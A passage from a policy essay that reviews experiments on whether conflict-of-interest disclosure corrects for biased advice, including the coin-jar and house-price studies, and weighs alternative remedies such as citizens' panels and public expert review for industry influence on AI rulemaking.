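Well-advised funders could also avoid a narrow rule by giving a general grant instead of paying for a comment, or by routing the money through a 501(c)(4). Closing a loophole usually means asking for more names, which strengthens the privacy objection, as the rejected provision on new members shows.

Disclosure can change how funders distribute their money. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews research on laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. One study found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic drugs in three classes. Another found that a federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more received more. If AI companies reacted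 the same way, they might drop small grants and give more to groups that did not mind being named.

### Do readers correct for bias?

Barrios and colleagues asked economists and members of the American public to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they believed short descriptions of research findings. They then disclosed a randomly chosen conflict of interest and asked how it affected that belief. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee by only 44%. This suggests that a list of funders without amounts, such as ITIF's, would still affect readers, though it might lead them to treat a small gift much like a large one.

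Control over the research mattered more than the size of the fee. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if it had waived that right. OSHA's question about prior review therefore covered something readers care about. In AI policy, when a think tank cites a study of a lab's models, it would help to know whether the lab could have seen or blocked the study first.

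Doctors seem to react strongly too. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which physicians were half as willing to prescribe drugs tested in industry-funded trials as drugs tested in government-funded ones. But these surveys only measure trust, and a reader who becomes more sceptical can end up judging the evidence less accurately.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested accuracy directly, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers paid 147 students to play a guessing game with six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisors" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisors earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned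 more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to only some of the estimators.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
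| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which did not offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and the typical error was larger. The increases in biased advice and in errors were statistically significant. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

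Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating because they have given a warning. But students generally undervalued the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth. This makes the experiment an imperfect test of discounting.

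A follow-up with 261 people used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same advisor for all four rounds, and advisors had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisors who didn't disclose their conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who disclosed theirs suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, which tended to make their guesses more accurate, but the advice they received was worse. A later replication also found more biased advice after disclosure, but little clear effect on estimators' guesses.

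People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling some students that the answer came from someone trying to push them in that direction made no significant difference. An official who reads that an AI law will cost €31 billion may likewise keep that figure in mind even after learning who paid for the estimate.

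In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers could build reputations, face penalties or feel bound by professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that they made it unrealistically easy to see when an adviser was lying. Lies are harder to detect in consultations. A Washington think tank comments often enough to have a reputation, but officials seldom find out whether its forecast of a rule's cost was right, and a wrong forecast may have been an honest mistake.

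Disclosure may also influence which money an organisation accepts. *Nothing to Declare*, a Psychological Science article reporting three experiments with real payments, concludes that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict altogether. A think tank can do this by turning down a grant, but a trade association cannot turn down its members' dues.

Disclosure can create social pressure in face-to-face settings. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments (*The Burden of Disclosure*) that people could trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, because they knew what the adviser stood to gain. According to Cain and Banker, this pressure weakens when people can quietly ignore the advice. An official can do that easily when reading a docket, but it may be harder in a meeting with a company's lobbyist.

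Consultations also differ from these games because officials hear from many groups, some of which will point out an opponent's exaggerations, while the estimators heard from one advisor. A better test would use an older rule whose actual costs are now known. Researchers could give officials the original submissions, disclose the funding to a random half of them, and see which half estimated the costs more accurately.

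### Remedies that don't depend on disclosure

Officials could look for groups that have not commented. NTIA did not publicise its consultation on open model weights widely, according to Aaronson, and very few consumers responded. From about 2010, Regulation Room, a Cornell University project, publicised several proposed US rules and ran moderated online discussions of them. It attracted people who had never commented on a rule, but moderators had to help them turn their experience into reasons and evidence that an agency could use. This is evidence that outreach can bring in new commenters, but not that it offsets industry's influence on the final rule.

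Governments can also pay for expertise. California's utilities regulator reimburses customer groups for the cost of lawyers and experts if taking part would cause the groups financial hardship and their work makes a "substantial contribution" to a decision. A payment shows that the regulator found the group's work useful, but not what it would have decided without that work. A similar fund could pay a charity to test an AI company's claims, but the charity would depend partly on the government and might hesitate to criticise it.

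An agency can also have experts examine the evidence in public. At OSHA's silica hearings, participants could question witnesses, and the agency arranged for the independent reviewers of its risk assessment to hear testimony in person. This would work even if a witness had hidden a funding tie, because a reviewer can find a flaw in a study without knowing who paid for it. But it requires reviewers with enough expertise and no stake in the outcome, who may be hard to find in AI.

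Citizens' panels avoid the problem of funded groups by choosing members of the public at random and giving them time to hear evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members of the public and a judge as chair, recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law. The following year, about 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. This shows that a panel can reach a conclusion the public accepts on a divisive subject. The Irish case is weaker evidence about AI rules, which involve technical choices that never go to a referendum. Companies could still influence a panel through the experts who brief it, so organisers would need to ask those experts about their funding.

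Aaronson recommends alternatives to ordinary consultations on AI, including citizen science, in which members of the public help collect or analyse evidence. The idea is promising because people who use AI systems at work or school can report problems that companies have not made public. But Aaronson does not test whether it would change policy.

Governments could also publish a fuller account of how they used submissions, as Australia did in part. This would make it easier for outsiders to spot weak reasons or arguments that officials ignored. Explanations alone don't make officials more responsive, since US agencies often cite comments without acting on them. If officials also listed which organisations made each argument, journalists and researchers could look for shared funders.
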